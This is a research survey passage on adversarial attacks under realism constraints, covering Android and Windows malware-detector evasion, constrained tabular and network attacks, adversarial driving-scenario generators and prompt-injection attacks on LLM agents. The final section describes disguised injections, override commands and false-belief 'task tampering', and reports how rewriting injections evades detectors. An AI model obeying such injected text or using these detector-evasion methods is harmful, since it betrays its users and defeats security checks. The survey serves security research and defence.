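Meeting these constraints usually changes features that the attacker had no wish to change. A piece of code copied from another program may need other pieces in order to work, and those have features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as $\eta$:

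$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change the attacker wanted. Suppose a detector gives a program a score of 2.0 and flags anything above zero. Each added piece of code has a feature that lowers the score by 1.2, so two pieces should be enough. If each piece also brings side effects that raise the score by 0.5, the attacker needs three. Side effects can also happen to help, and the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance.

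Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working object can fool the classifier only if some vector within the feature-space constraints also fools it. This is the earlier subset argument applied to working objects.

### One Android app

They tested the approach on DREBIN, a malware detector that records which permissions, web addresses and other components an Android app contains and adds up a weight for each. They assumed the attacker knows all the weights.

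The attack starts with a malicious app that DREBIN detects. It identifies the features that count most strongly as signs of a harmless app, then finds working pieces of code containing those features in real harmless apps. It ranks the pieces by how much each would lower the malicious app's score, including side effects, and adds them until DREBIN classifies the app as harmless. The copied code never runs, so the app behaves as before, and the attack disguises the code to keep tools from removing it as unused. The attack also rejects any piece that would add more than one permission, because early trials produced apps with suspiciously many permissions.

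Pierazzi and colleagues did this for 5,330 malicious apps that DREBIN had detected and 4,108 that Sec-SVM had detected. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker must change more features. They report a 100% success rate because every app that the attack managed to build evaded detection. But the software that moves the code failed on some apps, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 89.5% against DREBIN and 80.4% against Sec-SVM. When the altered app's score also had to fall well within the range of harmless apps, the rates were 85% and 73.3%.

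The failures came from bugs in a research tool that a determined attacker might fix. But they were more common where the attack had to add more code, so realism did reduce success somewhat in practice. Pierazzi and colleagues didn't report an unconstrained attack, but even if one had succeeded every time, the difference would have been only 11 to 27 percentage points.

The attack took more effort, because the attacker had to build a system for moving code between apps and needed full knowledge of the detector. Evading Sec-SVM meant changing more than 50 features on average. Computing time was modest, at under 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes. On general statistics, the vast majority of the altered apps stayed within the range that covers 99.7% of harmless ones. This supports the claim that the apps were inconspicuous, but it is weaker evidence than a test with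 human analysts would have been.

Sec-SVM's designers measured an attacker's effort by the number of features changed, much as image researchers measure an attack by the size of its pixel changes. By that measure, Sec-SVM looked much safer than DREBIN. But an attacker who copies code automatically can add 50 features almost as easily as 10, so the measure overstated the protection.

A more recent attack also succeeded under realistic constraints. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) attacked a machine-learning component of a widely used commercial antivirus product. This component classifies reports of what a program did while running in an isolated test environment. The attack could change the reported behaviour only in ways that left the malware working, though it didn't have to keep the program similar to the original. It still succeeded nearly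 100% of the time. The success rate fell to about 0% after several rounds in which the researchers retrained the model on successful attacks and attacked it again. The retraining covered only the kinds of change the researchers allowed for, so it may not stop an attacker who finds another.

### The same attack with and without the rules

Other researchers have measured the loss more directly on tabular data, where each case is a row of features. One method is to run an ordinary attack and discard the impossible results. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, did this with seven attacks on a classifier of network connections. A connection was invalid if it used two protocols at once or combined a protocol with a service that doesn't run on it. Up to 80.3% of an attack's results broke such rules. For most of the attacks, discarding these results reduced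 what Grini and colleagues call severity by 52% to 99.8%.

These figures are good evidence that the original results were inflated, but they probably exaggerate what an attacker would lose, because these attacks weren't designed to follow the rules. The gibberish jailbreaks were similarly tested against a filter they weren't designed to evade.

To find valid attacks, Ben-Tov and colleagues first used a program to extract rules that nearly all genuine records obey, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters. Their attack, TabPGD, then changed each record to fool a classifier, moving each numerical feature by at most one-thirtieth of its range. It kept each feature to a permitted type and value but ignored the rules linking different features. Finally, a logic solver changed some features until the record obeyed all the rules.

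The table gives shares of records. "Valid success" means that the altered record both fooled the classifier and obeyed the extracted rules.

| Records | TabPGD fooled the classifier | TabPGD, valid success | TabPGD with repair, valid success | Evolutionary search, valid success | Ordinary image attack, valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 99.8% | 19.3% | 67.0% | 43.5% | 0.3% |
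| Bank customers | 77.1% | 9.9% | 28.4% | 8.8% | 4.9% |
| Personal incomes | 86.6% | 16.3% | 32.5% | 20.5% | 3.5% |

The image attack, PGD, fooled the classifier every time, but almost none of its results were valid. It could change the numbers almost without limit, so it isn't a fair baseline for the other attacks. The TabPGD columns are a better comparison. On phishing pages, discarding TabPGD's invalid results lowered its success rate from 99.8% to 19.3%, but repairing them lowered it only to 67.0%. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from the attack not trying to obey the rules. Repair recovered less on the other two collections, where the attack still lost about 50 percentage points.

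The attack succeeded less often under stricter rules. Its success rate was about 78% with a small set of rules that missed most impossible bank records, and about 30% with a much larger set that caught most of them. The larger set still missed about a quarter of the impossible records that the researchers had made as a test, and about 12% of genuine bank records broke at least one of its rules. The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the measured one.

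Ben-Tov and colleagues also took 11 real phishing pages and tried to build the altered versions by hand. They succeeded with up to about 55% of them, and the finished pages evaded the detector while looking the same to visitors. Following the extracted rules worked no better here than changing as few features as possible. Eleven pages are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the test did produce working attacks rather than only altered data.

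### How much of the loss is weak search?

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) concluded that models in constrained domains are inherently more robust. Its best attacks on phishing data succeeded with valid inputs on 60% of records. Ben-Tov and colleagues extracted rules by the same method and reached 87.6%, which means much of the apparent robustness came from weak attacks.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, kept the rules fixed and changed only the search. One of their models correctly identified 93.6% of phishing addresses. An older gradient-based attack that tried to obey the rules lowered its accuracy only to 91.9%. Their improved version, which adjusts its step size during the attack and repairs some broken rules after every step, lowered it to 10.9%. Running an evolutionary search on the addresses where this attack failed lowered it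 further, to 8.9%. A tester with only the older attack would have concluded that the rules made the model safe. Four other models did better against the combined attack, but the most robust still identified only 58.0% of the addresses.

Traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, was much harder to alter. It had to obey 360 rules, such as a maximum packet size, and the gradient attacks failed against all five models. The evolutionary search reduced one model's accuracy to zero and another's from 95.1% to 40.8%, but barely affected the other three. With ten times as many search steps, accuracy fell to zero for three models and stayed at about 95% for the other two. Those two may be robust to valid attacks of this size, or a better search might beat them.

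In *TabularBench* (2024), the same researchers applied this attack to five detectors of Windows malware. Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, in apparent contrast to the Android results. The benchmark limits the total distance between the original and altered vectors to 0.5. If yes-or-no features are coded as 0 or 1, as is usual, adding even one exceeds this limit. Pierazzi and colleagues set no such limit, because nobody compares malware with its original version. The detectors and features also differed, so we can't tell from this contrast which constraint stopped the attack. But it suggests that a limit borrowed from image research can make malware detectors look safer than they are.

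Valid traffic may still fail to do what the attacker wants. *PLAA* (2026) describes changes to individual packets that kept the traffic valid and evaded detection, but sped up an attack that was meant to be slow. A test that checks only whether traffic follows network rules would count this as a success.

### What real attackers do

Real attackers may not use methods like these. Apruzzese and colleagues, a team from industry and universities, summed up their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the team could not identify anyone who had used gradients to build a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the team for the same conclusion about evading intrusion detectors, and for the view that the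 most practical attacks on these detectors are simple, blind changes that require no knowledge of the model and no queries to it.

Supposed counterexamples from "real-world" attacks need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases of such attacks, most from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, academics attacked real products without malicious intent. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

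The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence, because criminals rarely publish their methods and a defender who finds a malicious program may not be able to tell how its author developed it. The finding by Apruzzese and colleagues is also more than three years old. But it is consistent with what outsiders can do, since they seldom have a detector's parameters. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) also criticises laboratory attacks that assume unlimited queries to an intrusion detector.

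Malware authors have easier ways to evade detection. A common one, packing, compresses or encrypts a program so that its real code appears only when it runs. This alters most of the file, so it would score as very conspicuous on any measure based on the size of the change. Harmless software is sometimes packed too, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cite evidence that detectors which examine only the file learn to recognise packing instead of malicious code. But Pierazzi and colleagues note that antivirus companies often flag a program merely for being packed. Whether a packed program goes unnoticed depends on how many harmless programs look similar, which its distance from the original file can't measure.

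Gradient attacks can still reveal weaknesses that a real attacker might find more slowly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could follow much the same strategy without gradients by making random changes and keeping the best ones. The attacker would need to be able to test each version against the detector. Someone who can install a copy of an antivirus product can do that in private, but someone trying to get past a company's network monitor may be caught after a few attempts.

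## How do generators of driving tests balance collisions against believable traffic?

Tests of driving software should use traffic that the car could meet on a real road, because otherwise we learn little from a crash in a simulator. Tests of malware detectors need realism for a different reason, which is that malware has to evade detection. Test traffic doesn't have to, since a self-driving car can crash without anyone attacking it.

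Each test starts from a seed, a few seconds of recorded traffic, often from a public collection such as the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A simulator reproduces the scene, and a program called a scenario generator changes the path of one vehicle, the adversary, to make it hit the tested car. The target model is the planner, the software that decides how the tested car moves. Researchers measure effectiveness by the collision rate, the share of scenes in which the two vehicles collide.

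A generator designed only to cause collisions can produce absurd traffic. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier methods whose vehicles spin in place or make impossible turns to reach the tested car.

### How researchers measure believable traffic

The off-road rate is the share of generated paths on which the adversary crosses the edge of the road. *AnchorDrive* (2026) also counts collisions other than those between the adversary and the tested car, because an adversary that hits others on the way to its target isn't very believable.

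Limits on acceleration and turning rule out impossible motion. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) allows accelerations of up to 5 metres per second squared, while *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) allows up to 10. *Adv-BMT* also rejects any path whose direction changes by more than 0.8 radians per metre. This limit is lenient, because it permits a turning radius of 1.25 metres, and an ordinary car needs about 5 metres.

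A path can be physically possible and still be unlike normal driving, so researchers also compare the speeds and accelerations of generated vehicles with recorded ones. The usual measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the recorded distribution, $Q$ the generated one and $M$ their average, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P(i)\log_2\frac{P(i)}{M(i)}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q(i)\log_2\frac{Q(i)}{M(i)},$$

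where $i$ runs over ranges of speed or acceleration. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If half the recorded vehicles are slow and half are fast, but all the generated ones are fast, the divergence is about 0.31. Some researchers use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one would have to shift the values in one distribution to match the other.

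Neither measure accounts for where and when a vehicle moves at each speed. In the tests reported in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the generator whose vehicles had the most ordinary speeds also sent them off the road most often, on 62.3% of its paths.

### Why faithful traffic seldom crashes

Recorded traffic contains very few crashes, so a generator that copied it would produce very few. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *LD-Scene*, trained a diffusion model on nuScenes, a collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore. Without further guidance, the adversary hit the tested car in 1.26% of scenes. Adding a term that rewarded collisions raised this to 39.68%, while the adversary's off-road rate rose only from 11.44% to 13.15%. The loss of realism looks small, but about one adversary in nine left the road even without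 this term, so the model's ordinary traffic wasn't very believable to begin with.

The recordings may also offer few opportunities for a believable crash. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Zöllner, 2026) reports that the car being tested never moves in 20.44% of Waymo recordings, and that 30.39% of opening frames show no other road user within 10 metres of it. A distant vehicle may have to drive very oddly to reach it in time to collide. Zöllner's method therefore generates a new starting scene instead of only altering what happens next.

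The best evidence on the trade-off comes from an experiment with SaFeR, in which Cui and colleagues varied how realistic the adversary had to be. At each step, a model trained on recorded traffic ranks 3,969 possible moves by how likely a human driver would be to make them, and the adversary may choose only from the top of the ranking. Lowering the cutoff adds moves without removing any, so the subset argument applies, although SaFeR's step-by-step search may miss some collisions.

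| Moves allowed at each step | Collision rate | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

Allowing 20 moves instead of 10 nearly quadrupled the collision rate and barely changed the realism scores. Allowing 50 raised the collision rate by only three more percentage points but tripled the speed divergence. Requiring more realism did reduce collisions, but almost all of the reduction came from the 10-move limit.

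Peng and colleagues found a similar limit when they asked for more aggressive adversaries. The collision rate rose from 30.63% at their weak setting to 40.75% at the medium setting, then fell slightly to 39.33% at the strong setting, where the adversary also left the road more often.

### Collisions that no driver could avoid

If the adversary swerves across a metre ahead of the tested car, it will cause a crash however well the planner drives. Such a crash tests nothing. SaFeR therefore estimates whether the tested car could still escape from a situation $s$:

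$$V(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t} h(s_t).$$

Here $\pi$ is a way of driving the tested car, and $h$ is −1 at any moment $t$ when the cars are further apart than a small safety distance and 16 when they are closer. $V$ is therefore −1 if at least one way of driving keeps the cars apart throughout, and 16 if none does. A neural network approximates $V$ from 300,000 simulated interactions, and the generator avoids moves that would make $V$ positive.

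Cui and colleagues ran each scene twice to check the result. In the first run, the tested car followed its recorded path and couldn't react, which gave the collision rate. In the second, a planner called DiffusionPlanner drove the car, which gave the solution rate, or how often the car avoided the crash. Removing the feasibility rule raised SaFeR's collision rate from 76.1% to 82.7% but lowered its solution rate from 86.5% to 52.7%.

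The table shows their results on Waymo recordings. The last column gives the possible range for the share of scenes with a collision in the first run but not the second, because the two rates alone don't determine that share.

| Generator | Collision rate | Solution rate | Collisions the planner avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% | 24–51% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 26–54% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% | 17–55% |
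| Adv-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 24–32% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 63–76% |

Adv-BMT caused the most collisions, but SaFeR produced about twice as many avoidable ones even on the least favourable assumption. Cui and colleagues showed only that one planner failed to avoid most of Adv-BMT's collisions, which doesn't support their conclusion that those collisions were theoretically unavoidable. If a better planner could have avoided them, the scenes exposed a real weakness, which is what a tester wants.

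With DiffusionPlanner as the target model, SaFeR was the least effective of the five generators. The planner failed on about 13.5% of SaFeR's scenes, compared with 67.6% of Adv-BMT's. SaFeR learned what is avoidable partly from interactions in which DiffusionPlanner drove the car, so the solution rate may favour SaFeR. It would be fairer to run several planners and count the crashes that at least one of them avoided. Zöllner instead counts collisions that are the tested car's fault.

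Results with a car that can't react may also be a poor guide to how a planner would perform. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes training a planner called DiffusionDrive on several sets of dangerous scenes. Training on one set gave it the lowest collision rate in a test that replayed the traffic regardless of what the planner did. But when the planner's actions could affect what happened next, it crashed in 38.8% of scenes, compared with 37.5% before this training.

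### Do newer generators cause more collisions at equal realism?

Many papers compare their generators with CAT (2023) and SEAL, which builds on it. CAT uses a motion-prediction model to propose paths for a vehicle already in the scene, then picks one likely to cause a collision. SEAL adds driving skills learned from demonstrations and lets the adversary react.

Adv-BMT and COSTER work backwards from the crash, placing a new car in contact with the tested car and reconstructing how it might have got there. Adv-BMT chooses the crash position largely at random, while COSTER uses a model of where vehicles usually are and how they move. Kim and Choi, who developed COSTER, compared all four methods on Waymo recordings.

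| Generator | Recordings that yielded a collision scene | Collision rate | Off-road rate | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 8.9% | 53.2% | 12.3% | 0.278 | 0.237 |
| SEAL | 8.7% | 60.8% | 19.1% | 0.283 | 0.242 |
| Adv-BMT | 61.2% | 100% | 62.3% | 0.239 | 0.302 |
| COSTER | 74.1% | 100% | 10.2% | 0.249 | 0.098 |

COSTER beats CAT and SEAL in every column. But a method that starts from a crash always has a 100% collision rate, so the collision-rate column can't show whether COSTER or Adv-BMT is better. The first column is more informative because it counts the recordings from which a generator produced nothing usable. Part of COSTER's advantage over CAT comes from being able to add a car, whereas CAT has to use one that is already there.

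To find the source of the extra realism, Kim and Choi swapped parts between the two newest methods, COSTER and Adv-BMT. Adv-BMT's path model had an off-road rate of 62.3% with its own random crash positions and 19.4% with COSTER's positions. COSTER's path model had a rate of 51.8% when it used Adv-BMT's random positions. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing a plausible place for the crash. Every version kept the 100% collision rate, so the added realism did not reduce collisions.

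Adv-BMT looks better in Liu and colleagues' comparison, where it had to alter an existing vehicle. It collided in all 500 Waymo scenes, compared with 47.0% for CAT. Its speeds were about as realistic as CAT's and its accelerations slightly more so, but its adversary hit other traffic in 39.1% of cases, compared with 27.1% for CAT. The comparison didn't include the off-road rate, on which Adv-BMT later did badly.

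LD-Scene also had mixed results against two older methods, AdvSim and Strive. Its collision rate was 40.75%, compared with 24.72% for AdvSim and 22.69% for Strive, and its adversary left the road less often. But it hit bystanders in 4.93% of scenes, compared with less than 1% for the older methods. SaFeR has a stronger claim to have improved on its rivals without losing realism. On Waymo recordings, it produced more collisions than ReGentS, FREA and SAFE-SIM, and had lower divergences for both speed and acceleration.

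These results can't be combined into one ranking. The SaFeR, COSTER and Adv-BMT comparisons all use Waymo recordings and measure collisions with a car that follows its recorded path, but they select different scenes. LD-Scene uses nuScenes and a rule-based planner. Collision rates also depend heavily on the recordings used. In *CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), one generator reached rates of up to 46.4% on nuScenes and 83.1% on nuPlan, another collection.

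Results for the same method on the same dataset vary from paper to paper. CAT's collision rate on Waymo was 47.0% in one paper and 53.2% in another, while *CrashDiffuser* (2026) reports that CAT produced 441 valid collisions from 1,314 scenes after filtering, or 34%. Adv-BMT's speed divergence was 0.142 in its designers' tests and about 0.25 in Cui and colleagues' tests.

### Is leaving the road unrealistic?

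Nie and colleagues require every path to stay within the map's road rules and boundaries, because a path through a building is invalid, not just less desirable. Among valid paths, the tester can choose how to balance collisions against realism. They train one generator to favour collisions and another to favour realism, then blend the two generators' parameters in any proportion.

*RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't penalise an adversary for leaving the road, because vehicles often do so in real crashes. Penalising this and allowing it are both reasonable for the cases their supporters have in mind, but the off-road rate treats a car that skids onto the verge the same as one that drives through a building. RCG's scoring model can't separate them either, because it doesn't use map information, which is often missing or unreliable for crash videos.

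That model learned from surveillance footage of real accidents. Stoler and colleagues kept 144 crashes from about 1,000 videos, removing unavoidable crashes among others. They therefore follow real crashes in whether vehicles leave the road, but not in whether a driver could have escaped. This makes sense for a test, but it means they selected the crashes for usefulness as well as realism.

They then replaced the scoring rules in CAT and SEAL with RCG's. The tested cars succeeded in 39.2% of the new CAT scenes, up from 32.1%, and in 39.1% of the new SEAL scenes, up from 33.2%. The adversaries' accelerations became more like recorded ones, though only slightly for CAT, and their turning hardly changed. Because the rest of each generator stayed the same, this is good evidence that the more realistic adversaries were less effective. Planners trained against them nevertheless drove better on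 average than those trained against the originals.

### Do people accept the failures that generators find?

None of these comparisons measured whether people found the traffic believable. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked people about failure-causing images that five generators had made for image classifiers. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image needn't be realistic, since people may still recognise a dog in a heavily edited photograph.

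Two people judged whether each image was valid, and Riccio and Tonella set aside the images on which the two judges disagreed. Of the remaining images, people judged 4% of handwritten digits, 19% of house numbers and 9% of photographs invalid. The highest share of invalid images for a single generator was 40%, but that was only four photographs out of ten.

Changed labels were a bigger problem. If a generator turns a 5 into a 1 and the classifier answers "1", the classifier is right, but the test records a failure. Among valid house numbers, only 38% on average still showed the expected digit. One generator, Sinvad, searches the internal representation of an image-generating model. People judged 90% of its house numbers valid, but only 9% of those still showed the expected digit. About 8% of its recorded failures were therefore real mistakes by the classifier.

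Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators. Each uses a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training images, and rejects any new image that the network reconstructs badly. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted most of the images, so a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 88% of the time.

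The better validator, SelfOracle, caught 29 of the 95 images that people had judged invalid. All 29 came from one generator, and SelfOracle also rejected all 46 of that generator's valid images. On handwritten digits from another generator, both validators accepted all 18 images that people couldn't read, and each rejected at least 60 of the 75 readable ones. The training digits had plain black backgrounds, so the validators could flag a readable digit as abnormal because of noise that people ignored. Comparing a vehicle's speeds with recorded traffic carries the same risk, because a believable crash may look abnormal against data that contains almost no crashes.

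## Do inconspicuous prompt injections hijack agents less often than blunt ones?

A prompt injection often has to get past a detector as well as influence the agent, and wording that helps with one may hurt with the other. In a driving simulator, the adversary's path reaches the planner without any such screening.

A blunt injection openly commands the agent to drop its current task and do something else, often in capital letters or in the name of an administrator. An inconspicuous one reads like the text around it. *Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) gives an example of each, both meant to make an agent that analyses a company's earnings report recommend selling. The blunt version orders the agent to disregard all earlier instructions, while the inconspicuous one is a sentence of analyst's prose that describes rising costs and concludes in favour of selling.

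Whether an agent obeys an injection is separate from whether the agent or the user notices it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, scored twelve models on whether they obeyed and whether they recognised the attack, and found that agents which avoided harm had often failed to recognise it. According to *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), whether the user could notice depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after carrying out the injection.

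### Obedience and detection on the same tasks

Pai wrote 45 tasks in finance, law and general question answering. Each has a document of 200 to 400 words and a wrong answer the attacker wants. The blunt injections came from 20 templates, which included override commands, claims of authority, new roles for the agent and claims that colleagues had already agreed. A language model wrote the disguised injections after reading the document. It was told to copy the document's vocabulary and tone and to avoid the usual tell-tale phrases.

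The targets were Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model also served as the detector, given three blunt injections and two clean documents as examples. The success rate is the share of trials in which another language model judged that the agent had followed the injection.

| | Llama, blunt | Llama, disguised | Gemini, blunt | Gemini, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
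| Agent obeyed | 18.9% | 11.8% | 55.4% | 65.9% |
| Detector flagged the injection | 93.8% | 9.7% | 100% | 55.6% |
| Obeyed and undetected, if independent | 1.2% | 10.7% | 0% | 29.3% |
| Obeyed and undetected, possible range | 0–6.2% | 2.1–11.8% | 0% | 10.3–44.4% |

The last two rows are not in the paper. The third row uses the earlier formula for joint successes, which for Llama gives 0.189 × 0.062 = 0.012 for blunt injections and 0.118 × 0.903 = 0.107 for disguised ones. A tester who measured only obedience would conclude that disguise reduces the attacker's successes on Llama by more than a third. With the detector in place, disguised injections succeed about nine times as often as blunt ones. On Gemini, disguised injections succeeded more often both with and without the detector.

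For Gemini, this ranking holds without the independence assumption, because the detector caught every blunt injection and at least 10.3% of the disguised ones must have both worked and escaped detection. For Llama, the ranges overlap, so the order could be reversed. That seems unlikely, because the detector would have to miss mainly the blunt injections that worked and catch mainly the disguised ones that worked.

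The differences in obedience are much less certain than the differences in detection. Pai ran 135 disguised trials per model, all built on the same 45 tasks, and tested only the detection gap for statistical significance. The falls of 84 and 44 points in detection are too large to be chance, but the seven-point fall in obedience on Llama and the ten-point rise on Gemini could partly be chance.

The disguises may also have been better than a real attacker could produce. In Pai's threat model, the attacker knows the task's general field but hasn't seen the exact document, but the model that wrote the disguised injections had read that document.

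How much disguise helps depends on the examples the detector has been given. When Pai added one disguised example from each field to the detector's instructions, detection of disguised injections on Gemini rose from 54.8% to 90.4%. If obedience stayed at 65.9%, joint success would fall from 29.3% to about 6%, again assuming independence. On Llama, the same three examples raised detection only from 11.1% to 19.4%. The reported results don't include how often either detector flagged clean documents, so we can't tell whether the improvement on Gemini came with more false alarms.

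A stricter threshold would not have helped the original detector much. Gemini labelled 58 of the 60 disguised injections it missed as clean with high confidence, and nearly all of Llama's mistakes were also high-confidence. Pai also tried Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, which flagged 11.1% of the blunt injections and none of the disguised ones. This is weaker evidence that detectors miss disguised injections, because Llama Guard is designed to detect violence, hate and similar content rather than injections. Pai also had to use stand-ins for the disguised texts because the originals weren't in the logs.

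In another experiment, three copies of a model discussed each task for three rounds before answering. On Gemini, discussion reduced the success of blunt injections by 24% and of disguised ones by 37%. Applying these reductions to the rates in the table gives about 42% for blunt injections and 41% for disguised ones, so disguise no longer made an injection more likely to succeed. On Llama, discussion made both kinds more effective, and Pai reports that disguised injections succeeded 9.9 times as often as against a single agent. The starting rate for that comparison must have been lower than the 11.8% in the table, because 9.9 times 11.8% is more than 100%.

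### The same harm through different false beliefs

Pai's disguised injections differ from the blunt ones in tone, length, content and fit with the document, so the results can't show which of these mattered. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) kept more of the attack fixed. They built 90 cases for agents that do office work, maintain open-source software or settle disputes in an online marketplace. The attacker is a legitimate participant, such as a vendor or a buyer, who can write only in places that role normally controls. Within each case, the user's task, the location of the injection and the harmful outcome stay the same, and only the false belief the attacker tries to create changes.

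In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer wants $1,074.99 and can submit evidence for the agent to read. The buyer can ask for the larger sum directly, which targets the agent's objective, or misstate a fact the decision depends on. Zhang and colleagues call the second approach *task tampering* because the agent carries on with its task but uses a wrong amount, recipient or text.

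The table gives the share of attacked runs that ended in the harmful outcome, averaged over five models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The removal defence uses a language model to find and delete suspicious passages before the agent reads them.

| What the attacker targets | In the refund case, the buyer | No defence | No defence, 37 shared cases | Removal defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
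| Objective | asks for the larger sum | 15.0% | 9.4% | 2.4% |
| Rules | invents a policy that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 15.0% | 5.4% |
| Available actions | says the system can't process less | 19.0% | 17.6% | 3.9% |
| Current facts | states the larger sum as the authorised one | 18.6% | 21.8% | 12.1% |
| Consequences | warns of a chargeback if the refund is smaller | 13.7% | 11.3% | 2.7% |
| Meaning of the data | says the displayed sum leaves something out | 12.4% | 12.5% | 9.5% |

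With no defence, false rules, limits and facts worked more often than asking for the outcome, while the other two kinds worked less often. Only the advantage of false rules is clearly larger than chance would explain, at 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.4). In the first results column, the kinds were also tested on different sets of cases, because the researchers couldn't write a valid attack of every kind for every case. In the 37 cases where they could, asking for the outcome was the least successful of the six kinds. This comparison is fairer but rests on fewer cases.

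Which kind works best seems to depend on what the attacker wants to change. When the target was a specific value, such as an amount or an access level, false facts succeeded 23.3% of the time and objectives 9.4%. When it was free text, such as the body of an email, objectives succeeded 22.9% of the time and false facts 12.7%. A plausible reason is that an agent filling in an amount looks for a fact to copy, but would seldom add a paragraph to an email unless asked. The order also varied by setting, with objectives ahead of false facts in office work (19.2% to 10.7%) and behind them in the marketplace (8.0% to 17.4%).

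An attacker who can try several times does better by varying the attacks. With three attempts per case, at least one attempt succeeded in 24.8% of cases using objective attacks and in 33.3% using attacks drawn at random from the other kinds.

These comparisons don't include a truly blunt injection. Even the plainest version concerns the refund the agent is already handling and contains no order to abandon the task. The success rates also assume that the agent reaches the decision the attacker targeted. A real buyer wouldn't know exactly what the agent's user would ask, so some attacks would target decisions the agent never faces.

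The removal defence made the differences much larger. It cut the success of objective attacks by 84% and of false-fact attacks by 35%, leaving a gap of 9.7 points (interval 5.9 to 14.0). These joint success rates were measured directly, since a run counted as a success only if the attack survived the defence and the agent then did the harm.

These results also test the assumption that an attack's chance of getting past the defence is independent of its chance of working. Zhang and colleagues traced what happened to the attacks on two of the models, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The defence completely removed 78% to 85% of objective attacks, but only 26% to 34% of false facts and misread data. The false facts and misreadings that got through worked about as often as they had without the defence, so multiplying the share that got through by the undefended success rate would have been reasonable.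 For the other four kinds of attack on GLM-5, this would have overestimated success, because only 3 of the 79 attacks that got through worked (3.8%), compared with 14.1% without the defence. The attacks most likely to work were apparently also the easiest to recognise.

Other defences had a similar bias. Repeating the user's request after every piece of retrieved text cut the success rate of objective attacks from 15.0% to 6.3%, but that of false facts only from 18.6% to 15.8%. Restricting which tools the agent may use did little against any kind of attack, and lowered the overall success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. It doesn't stop an agent from paying too large a refund, for example, because the task requires the refund tool.

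### What happens when attackers rewrite for evasion

The results so far compare different attacks. Zhang and colleagues also made the same attacks harder to detect, which comes closer to measuring how much effectiveness an attacker loses by becoming stealthier. They rewrote each text for up to three rounds to evade a probe, a detector that is given the email or review containing the attack but not the user's request. Each rewrite had to target the same belief and justify the same harm as the original.

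The table compares the original and rewritten versions. The success rates cover four of the five models, so the rates for the original versions differ slightly from those in the previous table.

| What the attacker targets | Probe flagged original | Probe flagged rewrite | Success of original under removal defence | Success of rewrite under removal defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 98.9% | 74.3% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
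| Rules | 99.3% | 71.5% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Available actions | 89.3% | 49.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Current facts | 66.3% | 31.9% | 12.2% | 9.8% |
| Consequences | 95.9% | 68.5% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Meaning of the data | 80.9% | 44.3% | 9.3% | 6.1% |

Rewriting the attacks reduced detection by 25 to 40 points but did little to help them succeed under the removal defence. The success rate rose by less than one point for four kinds of attack and fell by 2.4 and 3.2 points for the two kinds that had been hardest to detect.

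One explanation is that evading the probe didn't help much against the removal defence, which had more information. Another is that the gentler wording influenced the agent less. The final success rates combine both effects, so they don't show how much each contributed.

A further version of the attacks weakly supports the second explanation. The researchers kept the original attack word for word and surrounded it with text designed to lower suspicion. The probe flagged 55.2% of the false facts, and success under the removal defence was 11.9%, almost the same as the original 12.2%. Completely rewritten attacks evaded the probe more often but succeeded less often. These differences are small and could be due to chance.

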